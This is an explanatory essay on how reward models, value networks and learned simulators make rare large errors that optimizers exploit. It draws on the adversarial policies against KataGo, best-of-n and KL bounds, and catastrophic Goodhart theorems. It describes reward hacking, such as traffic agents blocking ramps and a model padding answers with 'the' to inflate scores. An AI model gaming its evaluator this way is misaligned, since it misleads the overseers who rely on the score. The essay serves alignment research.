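# How a learned evaluator's error tails depend on the states an optimizer reaches

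## Learned evaluators, search and proxy error

A learned evaluator is a function, fitted to examples, that scores a state, such as a Go position or a language model's answer, by estimating how good it is. An optimizer is any process that produces candidate states and uses those scores to choose among them. Go programs and chatbot training both combine an evaluator with an optimizer, and in both the score is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as winning the game or giving a useful answer. Every learned evaluator makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends heavily on which states the optimizer reaches.

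KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, plays better when it examines more continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated a gain of about 325 Elo points from 8 simulated continuations a move, compared with none, and about 1,762 points from 512. (A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one.) All of that gain comes from consulting the same network more often. Yet the same paper presents a program that loses to amateurs, ranks at about 17 kyu (a beginner's level) on a public Go server, and still beats KataGo in most games when KataGo searches ten million continuations a move. It wins by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that retraining had not removed the weakness from KataGo's May 2024 network.

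### How a Go program judges and searches

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the parts of a Go program like KataGo to a human player's intuition and mental simulation. The intuition comes from a neural network with two main outputs. One, called the policy network, gives each possible move a probability of being good, and the other, called the value network, estimates who will win from the current position. The two usually share most of their layers, so engineers call them two "heads" of one network. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo largely follows, expresses the value as a number *v* between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define *v* as an estimate of the expected result.

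The network learns both outputs from self-play. The program plays games against itself, choosing every move by search, and the rules of the game determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)² on positions from those games and to bring the policy's probabilities closer to those the search produced. The next games use the improved network, which makes the search better and so gives the network better training targets.

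The value network gets little training signal. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, points out that an entire game yields only one noisy win-or-loss result. KataGo's main run drew about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. Those samples also come from positions the program tends to reach, so badly misjudging a position that self-play almost never produces adds almost nothing to the average training loss.

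The simulation part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each pass down the tree, called a visit, starts at the current position and follows moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the policy network and few earlier visits. When a visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, scores it with the value network, and includes that score in the averages of all the positions on the path. After the last visit, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

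The name comes from older versions, which scored a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that those random playouts are no longer used and that much of the performance now depends on the networks. The search therefore has no check on the value network except where a line of play reaches the end of a game, and everywhere else it averages the network's own estimates.

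The search is also extremely selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and did not lose any of their 100 games. Such a search reaches only a tiny, heavily filtered sample of the possible states, and the policy network does much of the filtering.

### Reward models

The rules of a game determine who won, but nobody can write a rule that determines whether an answer is helpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual alternative. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers while keeping it close to a reference model.

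The step from comparisons to scores normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out. The reward model *r* gives each answer a single number. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred about 88% of the time. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. Reinforcement learning can use the trained evaluator, and so can best-of-n, a simpler optimizer that draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

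A reward model therefore does much the same job as a value network. The result of a Go game can later be used to correct the value network, but many chatbot answers never produce a comparable result for correcting the reward model.

### Proxy error and its tail

Write V for the true value of a state, U for the proxy score that the evaluator gives it, and X for the error:

U = V + X.

For a reward model, V is how good the answer really is, by whatever standard the developers care about. For a Go position, V could be the result under perfect play, or the chance that this program beats this opponent from that position. These two Go values can differ, since a program may lose from a position that perfect play would win.

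Suppose, for example, that an employer hires by written test. Applicants' skill averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 8, and luck on the day adds or subtracts points with a standard deviation of 4. Both follow a normal curve, so skill accounts for 64/(64 + 16), or 80%, of the variance in scores. If an applicant scores 80, which is 20 points above average, the best estimate of their skill is 76, with the other 4 points due to luck. Hiring the top scorer is still the best choice the test allows, even though it selects partly for luck.

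Luck is this harmless because large amounts of it are so rare. The error tail describes that rarity. It is how fast the probability P(X > t) falls as t grows, for states drawn from a stated distribution. The definition has to include the distribution because a given network makes a fixed error on a given state, so the only randomness is in which state is drawn.

A light tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the formal version: X is heavy-tailed if e^(λt) · P(X > t) grows without limit for every λ > 0, however small. A normal distribution is light-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives these figures:

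| t | P(X > t) | Chance that an error above t also exceeds t + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 6% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 0.003% |

A power law is heavy-tailed. The one below has P(X > t) = 0.16/t³ for t of 1 or more, a scale that makes it match the normal curve at t = 1:

| t | P(X > t) | Chance that an error above t also exceeds t + 1 |
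|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 13% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 in 170 | 42% |
| 5 | 1 in 780 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 in 6,250 | 75% |

Someone who checked a hundred states would have trouble telling the power-law errors from the normal ones. An optimizer that draws ten thousand candidates will probably meet an error above 10 under the power law, but almost certainly won't under the normal curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing a proxy harder becomes useless or harmful.

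A value network's error cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because an estimated chance of winning is never off by more than 100 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues note that the same is true of reward models, because they accept only finitely many inputs. They count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. For a Go program, the practical question is how often the network makes a near-total error, such as scoring a lost position as a certain win.

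### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms behind it. They imagine a selector that admits only states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and ask how well the admitted states meet the true goal.

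In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise. The written test is one example. For an example in Go, suppose that ten moves each leave a true winning chance of 50%, and that the value network scores each with an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring move will score about 53% on average. The program then slightly overestimates its winning chance but loses nothing, because the move it picked is as good as the others. Every imperfect proxy has this effect, but someone who knows the size of the noise can allow for it.

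In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned relation may have been an approximation that was accurate only where there was data, as when a simple curve fits the observed points well but is badly wrong beyond them. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

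The positions that beat KataGo are extremal in this sense. They contain a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, a shape that rarely arises in normal games. Wang and colleagues found that in games KataGo lost this way, it typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. A correction for ordinary noise would not help, because it might only lower the estimate from 99% to 96% when the group is about to be captured.

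*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the contrast to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Typical outputs avoid the extremal problem, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. The KataGo case is more complicated because an opponent, rather than KataGo's own search, led the game into unusual positions. Manheim and Garrabrant put failures caused by another agent in a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, but they allow that such an agent may work by creating extremal effects. The cyclic positions belong in both categories.

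Their remaining category, causal Goodhart, covers proxies that correlate with the goal but do not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If good answers are long only because they are informative, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then favors longer answers that are no better.

### Four steps from error to harm

A possible solution to the puzzle is that a wrong evaluation does harm only at the end of a chain of four steps:

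1. *Generation.* The search has to produce the state. A position that no line of search reaches costs nothing, however badly the network would have scored it.
2. *Overscoring.* The evaluator has to score the state too high from the chooser's point of view. In a two-player game this includes underrating the opponent's best reply, which makes one's own move look better than it is.
3. *Preference.* The inflated score has to beat the rivals. Ten extra points make no difference to a move that trails by forty.
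4. *Commitment.* The optimizer has to act before anything exposes the mistake. In Go, further visits may run on to the capture and drag the average down in time. Plain best-of-n has no such second look, and the top-scoring answer simply goes out.

For any kind of state, the probability of harm is the product of four factors, each conditional on the steps before it. In an invented example, a certain kind of position comes up in one game in 10,000, the network overscores it half the time, the inflated move outscores the alternatives one time in five, and the search misses the mistake one time in ten. The flaw then harms the program's play in one game in a million, and no ordinary series of test games would reveal it.

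Evidence could overturn the chain. It would be incomplete if, for example, wrong evaluations did most of their harm during training, by leading the policy network to favor bad actions. The chain also doesn't establish whether a stronger search increases or reduces the effect of errors overall. More visits generate more states, where more errors can occur, but they also extend the search further past each state, which catches more errors.

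The chain explains how a network can be an excellent guide and still be easy to exploit. An opponent who can force the position in every game raises the first factor from 1 in 10,000 to 1. Even though the network and its search are unchanged, harm now occurs in 1 game in 100. If the opponent can also choose the versions of the position that the network overscores most and the search is slowest to correct, the other three factors rise too, and the program may lose nearly every game.

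## How error tails depend on the distribution of states

Write X(*s*) for an evaluator's error on a state *s*, and *d* for a distribution of states. The error tail under *d* is then

T_d(t) = P(X(*s*) > t), for *s* drawn from *d*.

One evaluator therefore has a separate error tail for each distribution *d* of states. If *d* includes only states that the evaluator scores accurately, the tail is short. If *d* puts all its weight on one state where the error is 30, the error always exceeds 10.

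The two kinds of distribution that matter most are the reference distribution and the distribution of states that an optimizer reaches or finally picks. The reference distribution is the source of the evaluator's training examples or of the optimizer's first candidates. For a chatbot, it could be the language model's answers before any optimization.

### A one-in-a-million flaw

Suppose that under the reference distribution, the true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is independent of V and normal with standard deviation 0.5. The exceptions are bad states, which occur with probability *p* = 1/1,000,000. The evaluator scores each bad state at 20, but its true value is −10, so the error is 30.

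Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the bad states. They raise the evaluator's root-mean-square error only from 0.500 to 0.501, and the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.894 with or without them. A tester who checked 10,000 random states would have a 99% chance of seeing no bad states, and would need to check about three million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

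Now let best-of-*n* use this evaluator. Each draw misses the bad states with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of *n* draws finds one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A bad state always wins if one is drawn, because an ordinary state would have to be almost 18 standard deviations above average to score 20. If none is drawn, the winner's true value averages 80% of its score, because V accounts for 80% of the variance in ordinary scores. With 10,000 draws, the best ordinary score averages 4.31 and the true value behind it 3.45. There is a 1% chance of drawing a bad state, which has a true value of −10, so the expected true value is about 0.99 × 3.45 − 0.01 × 10, or 3.3.

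| Draws (*n*) | Chance of picking a bad state | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 14.6 | −4.7 |

The expected true value peaks at around 16,000 draws and drops below zero at around 350,000, while the proxy score keeps rising throughout. At 10,000 draws the flaw lowers true value by only about 0.13 points, so the evaluator is a good guide up to that point, and anyone who had used it only within that range would have good reason to trust it.

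### The same evaluator with different proposals

A second optimizer also keeps the highest-scoring of *n* candidates, but 1% of its proposals are bad states and the rest follow the reference distribution. With 100 draws, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one bad state, and its expected true value is about −5.5, which is worse than best-of-*n* does with a million draws.

The two cases are so similar because the risk depends mostly on *n* times *p*, the expected number of bad states among the candidates. This is 1 both for a million draws at one in a million and for a hundred draws at one in a hundred. An optimizer can reach bad states by drawing more candidates or by drawing from a distribution where bad states are more common, and the second way can take far fewer draws.

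The evaluator is the same in every row of the next table.

| Source of states | P(X > 1) | P(X > 3) | P(X > 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 2.3% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Picks of best-of-100 | 17% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second optimizer's proposals | 3.3% | 1% | 1% |
| Picks of best-of-1,000,000 | 84% | 63% | 63% |

Best-of-*n* draws every sample from the reference distribution, so changing *n* affects which states it picks but not the relative frequencies of the states it reaches. The second optimizer has changed which states it reaches, so its error tail is already bad before any selection takes place. At the generation step in the chain from error to harm, best-of-*n* makes more attempts, while the second optimizer is more likely to produce a state with a large error at each attempt.

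Reinforcement learning belongs with the second optimizer, and its proposals keep changing as it trains. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer. A standard training method can make the best answers exponentially rare partway through training while the average reward rises, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this. The case is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that bad answers appear. It still shows that the starting model's frequencies can be a poor guide to what the optimizer generates later, and so can an error tail measured on the starting model be a poor guide to the evaluator's later errors.

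### Measuring how far an optimizer has moved

Developers often use the KL divergence to track how far an optimizer has moved from a reference distribution. If *q* is the optimizer's distribution over states and *d* is the reference, the divergence is the average of log(*q*(*s*)/*d*(*s*)) over states drawn from *q*. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-*n* there is a simple formula,

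KL ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Many papers had used this expression as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound and can be far above the true value. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers. The most best-of-*n* can do is always return the better one, so its divergence from the reference never exceeds log 2 (about 0.7 nats), while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

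The same ceiling exists for the bad states. If their total probability under *d* is *p*, an optimizer that picked only bad states would make each of them 1/*p* times as likely as before, so log(*q*/*d*) would equal log(1/*p*) on every pick. Conditioning on any event of probability *p* gives this value, which is 13.8 nats for one in a million. The formula for best-of-*n* gives 3.6 nats at 100 draws, 8.2 at 10,000 and 12.8 at a million. When *n* equals 1/*p*, the formula gives about one nat less than log(1/*p*), and best-of-*n* finds a bad state 63% of the time.

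It would be tempting to conclude that an optimizer is safe while its divergence is well below 13.8 nats. For best-of-*n* in this example that is roughly right. For optimizers in general it is wrong, because an optimizer can do a lot of damage without picking bad states every time. Picking them with probability *q* costs at least

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A 1% share of bad states adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, so by this measure the second optimizer's proposals barely differ from the reference. With the 3.6 nats that best-of-100 uses, a different optimizer could pick bad states 31% of the time, while best-of-100 picks them 0.01% of the time. A limit on KL divergence limits the damage, but for very rare states it is too loose to give much protection. How loose it is depends on the error tail, which Kwa and colleagues address in separate theorems.

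### The coverage bound

A different measure of movement gives a tighter link between the two tails. Let *w*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)/*d*(*s*) be the factor by which the optimizer makes a state more or less likely. The average size of the error under the optimizer is then the average of *w* × |X| under the reference distribution, since weighting each reference state by *w* turns one distribution into the other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two factors:

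average |X| under *q* ≤ √(average of *w*² under *d*) × √(average of X² under *d*).

The average of *w*² is the coverage coefficient C. Because *w* averages 1, C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (*w* − 1)² under *d*. The average error under the optimizer is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under the reference distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for reward models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, where √C is the factor by which optimization can amplify the training error.

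The same argument works for tails. Replace |X| with an indicator that is 1 when the error exceeds t and 0 otherwise, and the inequality becomes

P(X > t) under *q* ≤ √(C × P(X > t) under *d*).

Applying these to the example requires C for best-of-*n*. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-*n* is at most (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). Adding one gives C ≤ *n*²/(2*n* − 1), a bound of about *n*/2. For the second optimizer's proposals, nearly all of C comes from the bad states, which contribute 0.01²/*p*, or 100.

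| Source of states | C | Chance of a bad state: bound | Actual | Average error: bound | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks of best-of-100 | 50 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Picks of best-of-10,000 | 5,000 | 7% | 1% | 35 | 1.2 |
| Picks of best-of-1,000,000 | 500,000 | 71% | 63% | 354 | 19 |
| Second optimizer's proposals | 101 | 1% | 1% | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The bounds on the probability of a bad state are useful, and two of them are close to the true probability. The bounds on the average error are much weaker. No error in the example is larger than 30, so a bound of 35 or 354 adds no information.

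The average-error bound is loose because it has to hold for every evaluator with the same root-mean-square error. For the evaluator in this example, almost all of the squared error is harmless noise on ordinary states. Another evaluator could have a root-mean-square error of 0.501 and be perfectly accurate except on the one-in-a-million states, where it would be wrong by 501 points. If an optimizer picked only those states, C would be a million, √C would be 1,000, and the bound would equal the actual error of 501 points. Someone who knows only the training error can't rule out that second evaluator.

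The chi-squared divergence is also more sensitive than the KL divergence to states that become much likelier. For a state that has become a million times likelier, the term in the average is 13.8 for the KL divergence and a million for C. This is why the second optimizer's proposals can be only 0.08 nats from the reference and still have a C of 101, twice that of best-of-100.

Neither measure helps with a state that the reference distribution never produces. *w* is infinite at such a state, and so is C if the optimizer goes there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a simpler coverage coefficient, the largest value of *w* on any state, and reaches the same conclusion that the guarantee is void if the training data doesn't cover the states an adversary will visit.

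### Low training error and high regret

The coverage bound is an upper limit, but *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no selection method is guaranteed to do far better. The paper measures an optimizer's regret, the true reward it loses compared with some better way of choosing answers. The optimizer can draw answers from a base model and see the reward model's scores. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and C* the coverage coefficient of the better way of choosing.

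For every selection method, they show, there is a combination of true reward and reward model for which the regret is at least

¼ √(C* × ε²).

If ε is 0.1 and C* is 100, the regret can be 0.25, two and a half times the reward model's typical error. This can happen because the average error can be low even when the errors on rare answers are large. If the best answers are rare, the reward model may score those answers wrongly, and the optimizer would have no way to detect the error from what it can observe.

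For best-of-*n*, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on regret has two parts. One is proportional to C*/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, and shrinks with more draws because the candidates are more likely to include good answers. The other is √(*n* × ε²), which grows with more draws. It has the same form as the coverage bound, since C for best-of-*n* is about half of *n*. The researchers also construct cases where the regret itself, not just the bound, grows at about that rate, by placing the errors on answers so rare that they are likely to be drawn only when *n* is large, as in the one-in-a-million example.

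Best-of-*n* has only one setting, *n*. Raising it improves the chance of finding a good answer but also weakens the only protection against bad ones. Huang and colleagues control these two effects separately. Their method draws *n* answers, computes a threshold score, and returns an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A second setting limits the factor by which any answer's probability can increase, regardless of *n*. If the limit were 100, an optimizer would pick the bad states in the example at most once in 10,000 times, even after a billion draws. The method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In their experiments, its accuracy stayed roughly steady with more draws, while the accuracy of best-of-*n* fell.

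Methods of this kind are called pessimism because they treat unfamiliar answers as worse than their scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes the advantage in terms of how well the data covers different policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The guarantee for pessimism depends only on coverage of the best policy, while the guarantee for greedy selection depends on coverage of a whole class of policies that the optimizer might end up with. However, pessimism is harder to implement, and it gives up some good answers because its limit on how far any answer can rise applies to rare excellent answers as well as rare terrible ones.

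### Proxies that correlate with the goal until someone optimizes them

These results concern a single choice among answers, but an optimizer that acts over many steps has more ways to reach unfamiliar states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that people choose a proxy with some typical behavior in mind. Their definition therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

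One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. The optimized cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp this way, so these states had almost no weight in the correlation.

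The same thing happened in all five of their environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimized without limits | Best result with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
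| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty in the last column grows with the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward, so that row compares one learned evaluator with another. The other four rows are better evidence because the researchers could compute the true rewards directly.

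Small changes in a policy's individual decisions can add up to a large change in the states it visits, and the error tail depends on those states. In the insulin case, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision and still drive a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual decisions produced no improvement over the base policy (the best results were −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, against −72.6 for the base policy). Penalizing changes in the states visited worked much better.

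How much does a correlation guarantee, then? Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen it by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let *r* be the correlation, G the gain in proxy reward and χ² the chi-squared divergence. The gain in true reward is then at least

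*r*G − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − G²).

In the one-in-a-million example, *r* is 0.894. For best-of-10, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.76, and the actual gain is 1.38. The guarantee shrinks to zero at about 50 draws. Beyond that, a correlation of 0.894 is compatible with optimization making things worse, although in the example this doesn't happen until around 350,000 draws. The two thresholds are so far apart because the guarantee uses only the correlation, which doesn't show where the errors are.

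Both bounds apply only if the optimizer stays within the states that the base policy sometimes visits. Liu and colleagues point out that in other states the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. To address this, they train the policy against the worst reward function that the correlation allows, and in their experiments this gave better worst-case results than the chi-squared penalty.

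### Policies that look for model error

All of these bounds take the optimizer's distribution as given. Dann and colleagues ask which policy would expose the evaluator's errors most, and whether anyone could find it. They study learned simulators, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Developers train a policy inside such a simulator and then use it in the real world, so the return in the simulator is the proxy score and the return in the real world is the true value. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

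The obvious way to find the worst policy is to compare real and simulated returns for every policy, which is hopeless. Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The states, the actions and the real world's transitions stay the same, but the reward for each step becomes the size of the simulator's prediction error at that step. A policy that does well on this problem is one that keeps returning to places where the simulator is wrong. Their theorem is that, for every policy,

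gap between real and simulated return ≤ γ × L × (highest achievable total error reward).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and L limits how sharply the simulator's value estimates can change between nearby states.

The theorem goes in only one direction, although the paper calls this relationship a duality, which suggests that the two problems are equivalent. If no policy can collect much error, no policy has a large gap. But a policy that collects a lot of error may have no gap, because some errors don't affect the return. Elsewhere, the paper gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator may predict the static badly, and an error-seeking policy might watch it, but no policy's real return depends on it. Error-seeking is therefore a good way to search for exploitable mistakes, but some of the errors it finds will be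 harmless.

The search works in practice on small problems. In one demonstration, an agent must cross a room through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushes it down. Data from random movement rarely included the gap, so the first simulator modeled the wind there incorrectly. The error measure identified the gap, the next rounds of data collection concentrated on it, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

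Dann and colleagues then tried five simulated control tasks, with training data that deliberately underrepresented difficult situations such as a leg striking the ground. Sampling where the error was high reduced the prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with a simulator trained only on the original data. The average error also fell in four of the tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The pendulum simulator had therefore become better for an optimizer that might visit those situations, despite its higher average error.

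A final experiment tested whether this affected an optimizer. The researchers built simulators of four tasks in two ways, one guided by model error and the other using data collected by a reward-seeking agent. They then trained new policies inside each simulator. The policies from the error-guided simulators came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks, while those from the other simulators failed on three. The reward-seeking agent had gathered a million steps of real experience, but evidently not in the states the new policies would reach.

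Computing the method's error reward requires knowing what really happens next in each state the policy visits, which is easy for a pendulum but hard elsewhere. A robotics lab can run the real system and observe the result. Doing the same for a reward model would require a trustworthy judgment of every strange answer that an error-seeking policy produced, and developers train reward models because such judgments are expensive.

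## When rare large errors dominate selection: the tail theorems and a test on reward models

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a proxy score is heavy-tailed, a limit on KL divergence may give no protection. An optimizer can then raise its average score without bound while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily small. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the limit is effective, and relaxing it lets the true value grow indefinitely.

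These theorems define every tail under the base policy, the language model before optimization, which serves as the reference distribution. The same reward model can therefore meet the condition for trouble with one base policy but not another.

### Unlimited score at almost no KL cost

The proof moves a small amount of probability a long way. Suppose scores average zero under the base policy, and choose a gain *c* and a much larger threshold *t*. The new policy gives answers that score above *t* a total probability of *c*/*t*. It makes all of these answers more likely by the same factor and all the others slightly less likely. The high-scoring answers then add at least (*c*/*t*) × *t*, or *c*, to the average score. The KL cost is about

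(*c*/*t*) × log[(*c*/*t*) / P(U > *t*)].

As *t* grows, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > *t*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the product goes to zero. The next table shows this product for a gain of at least 10 points under three tails: a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential with P(U > *t*) = e^(−*t*), and the power law 0.16/*t*³ from the earlier table.

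| Threshold *t* | Share of answers above *t* | KL, normal | KL, exponential | KL, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 9.9 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5 million | 10 | 0.0003 |

Other ways to gain 10 points under the normal curve require less KL divergence, but all require at least 50 nats. In general, a divergence of *d* nats from a normal distribution allows a gain of at most √(2*d*) standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for light tails, where limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL limit does.

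If the true value V is light-tailed and the KL divergence is close to zero, the average of V stays close to its average under the base policy, however high the proxy score goes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name slightly overstates the result, because the optimized policy is about as good as the base policy. The two policies are also hard to tell apart. In the last row of the table, they give the same kind of answer 99,999 times out of 100,000.

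The change would show up in the coverage coefficient C. For the power law, C is about 6 million in the third row, where the KL divergence is 0.022, and it keeps rising as the KL divergence falls.

Another theorem extends the result to chatbots, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The extension holds because the tokens determine the final text, and the score depends only on that text.

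These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. To learn to give an answer that scores a million, a model would normally have to produce one during training, where a developer watching for outliers could notice it. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They see more danger in adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. The optimizer can then improve its answers, exploit the evaluator more often, or exploit it more severely, and more severe exploitation need not increase the divergence.

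They demonstrated this with an artificial error, a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus this bonus, with a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, it wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed a billion. The researchers point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

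### When more optimization keeps helping

The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the optimizer selects for true value exactly as it would if the reward were V alone. It also selects for error, which adds to the KL divergence but doesn't lower true value. As the penalty weakens, the average true value rises without limit, provided that V has no upper limit.

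The theorem's wording allows exponential tails, but the argument holds only for slightly lighter ones. With the exponential tail in the table, each extra point requires about one more nat, so for β below 1 the gain from going further always exceeds the added penalty, and no optimal policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues get similar results for a simpler optimizer, which accepts any answer that scores above a threshold *t*. Suppose *t* is 100 and the error follows the power law. An average answer, with V = 0, needs an error above 100 to pass, and an answer 2 points better needs an error above 98. Errors above 98 are only 6% more common than errors above 100, so passing is hardly any evidence of quality. With normal errors, the better answer is about 80 million times as likely to pass, even at a threshold of 10.

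The last column of the earlier tail tables, the chance that an error above *t* also exceeds *t* + 1, shows this difference. If that chance falls to zero as *t* grows, as it does for a normal curve, and the error is independent of an unbounded V, then the average true value of accepted answers rises without limit. In the opposite theorem, that average returns to its level before selection. This theorem requires the tail of V to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of *t*, and the error to be subexponential, meaning that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.

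Exponential errors fall between the cases these two theorems cover. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze them for a true value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection leaves the average true value unchanged, above its average before selection. They also show that heavy-tailed errors can be harmless if the true value has an even heavier tail. In that case, if both follow power laws, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates approaches 1.

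Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 draws to see how soon true value starts to fall, which theorems about limits don't show. They gave the true value a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors a standard deviation of 1, so that the proxy was good in ordinary use. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), it peaked in five of six cases at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws, well within reach of a real optimizer, and then declined.

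### Errors that depend on the true value

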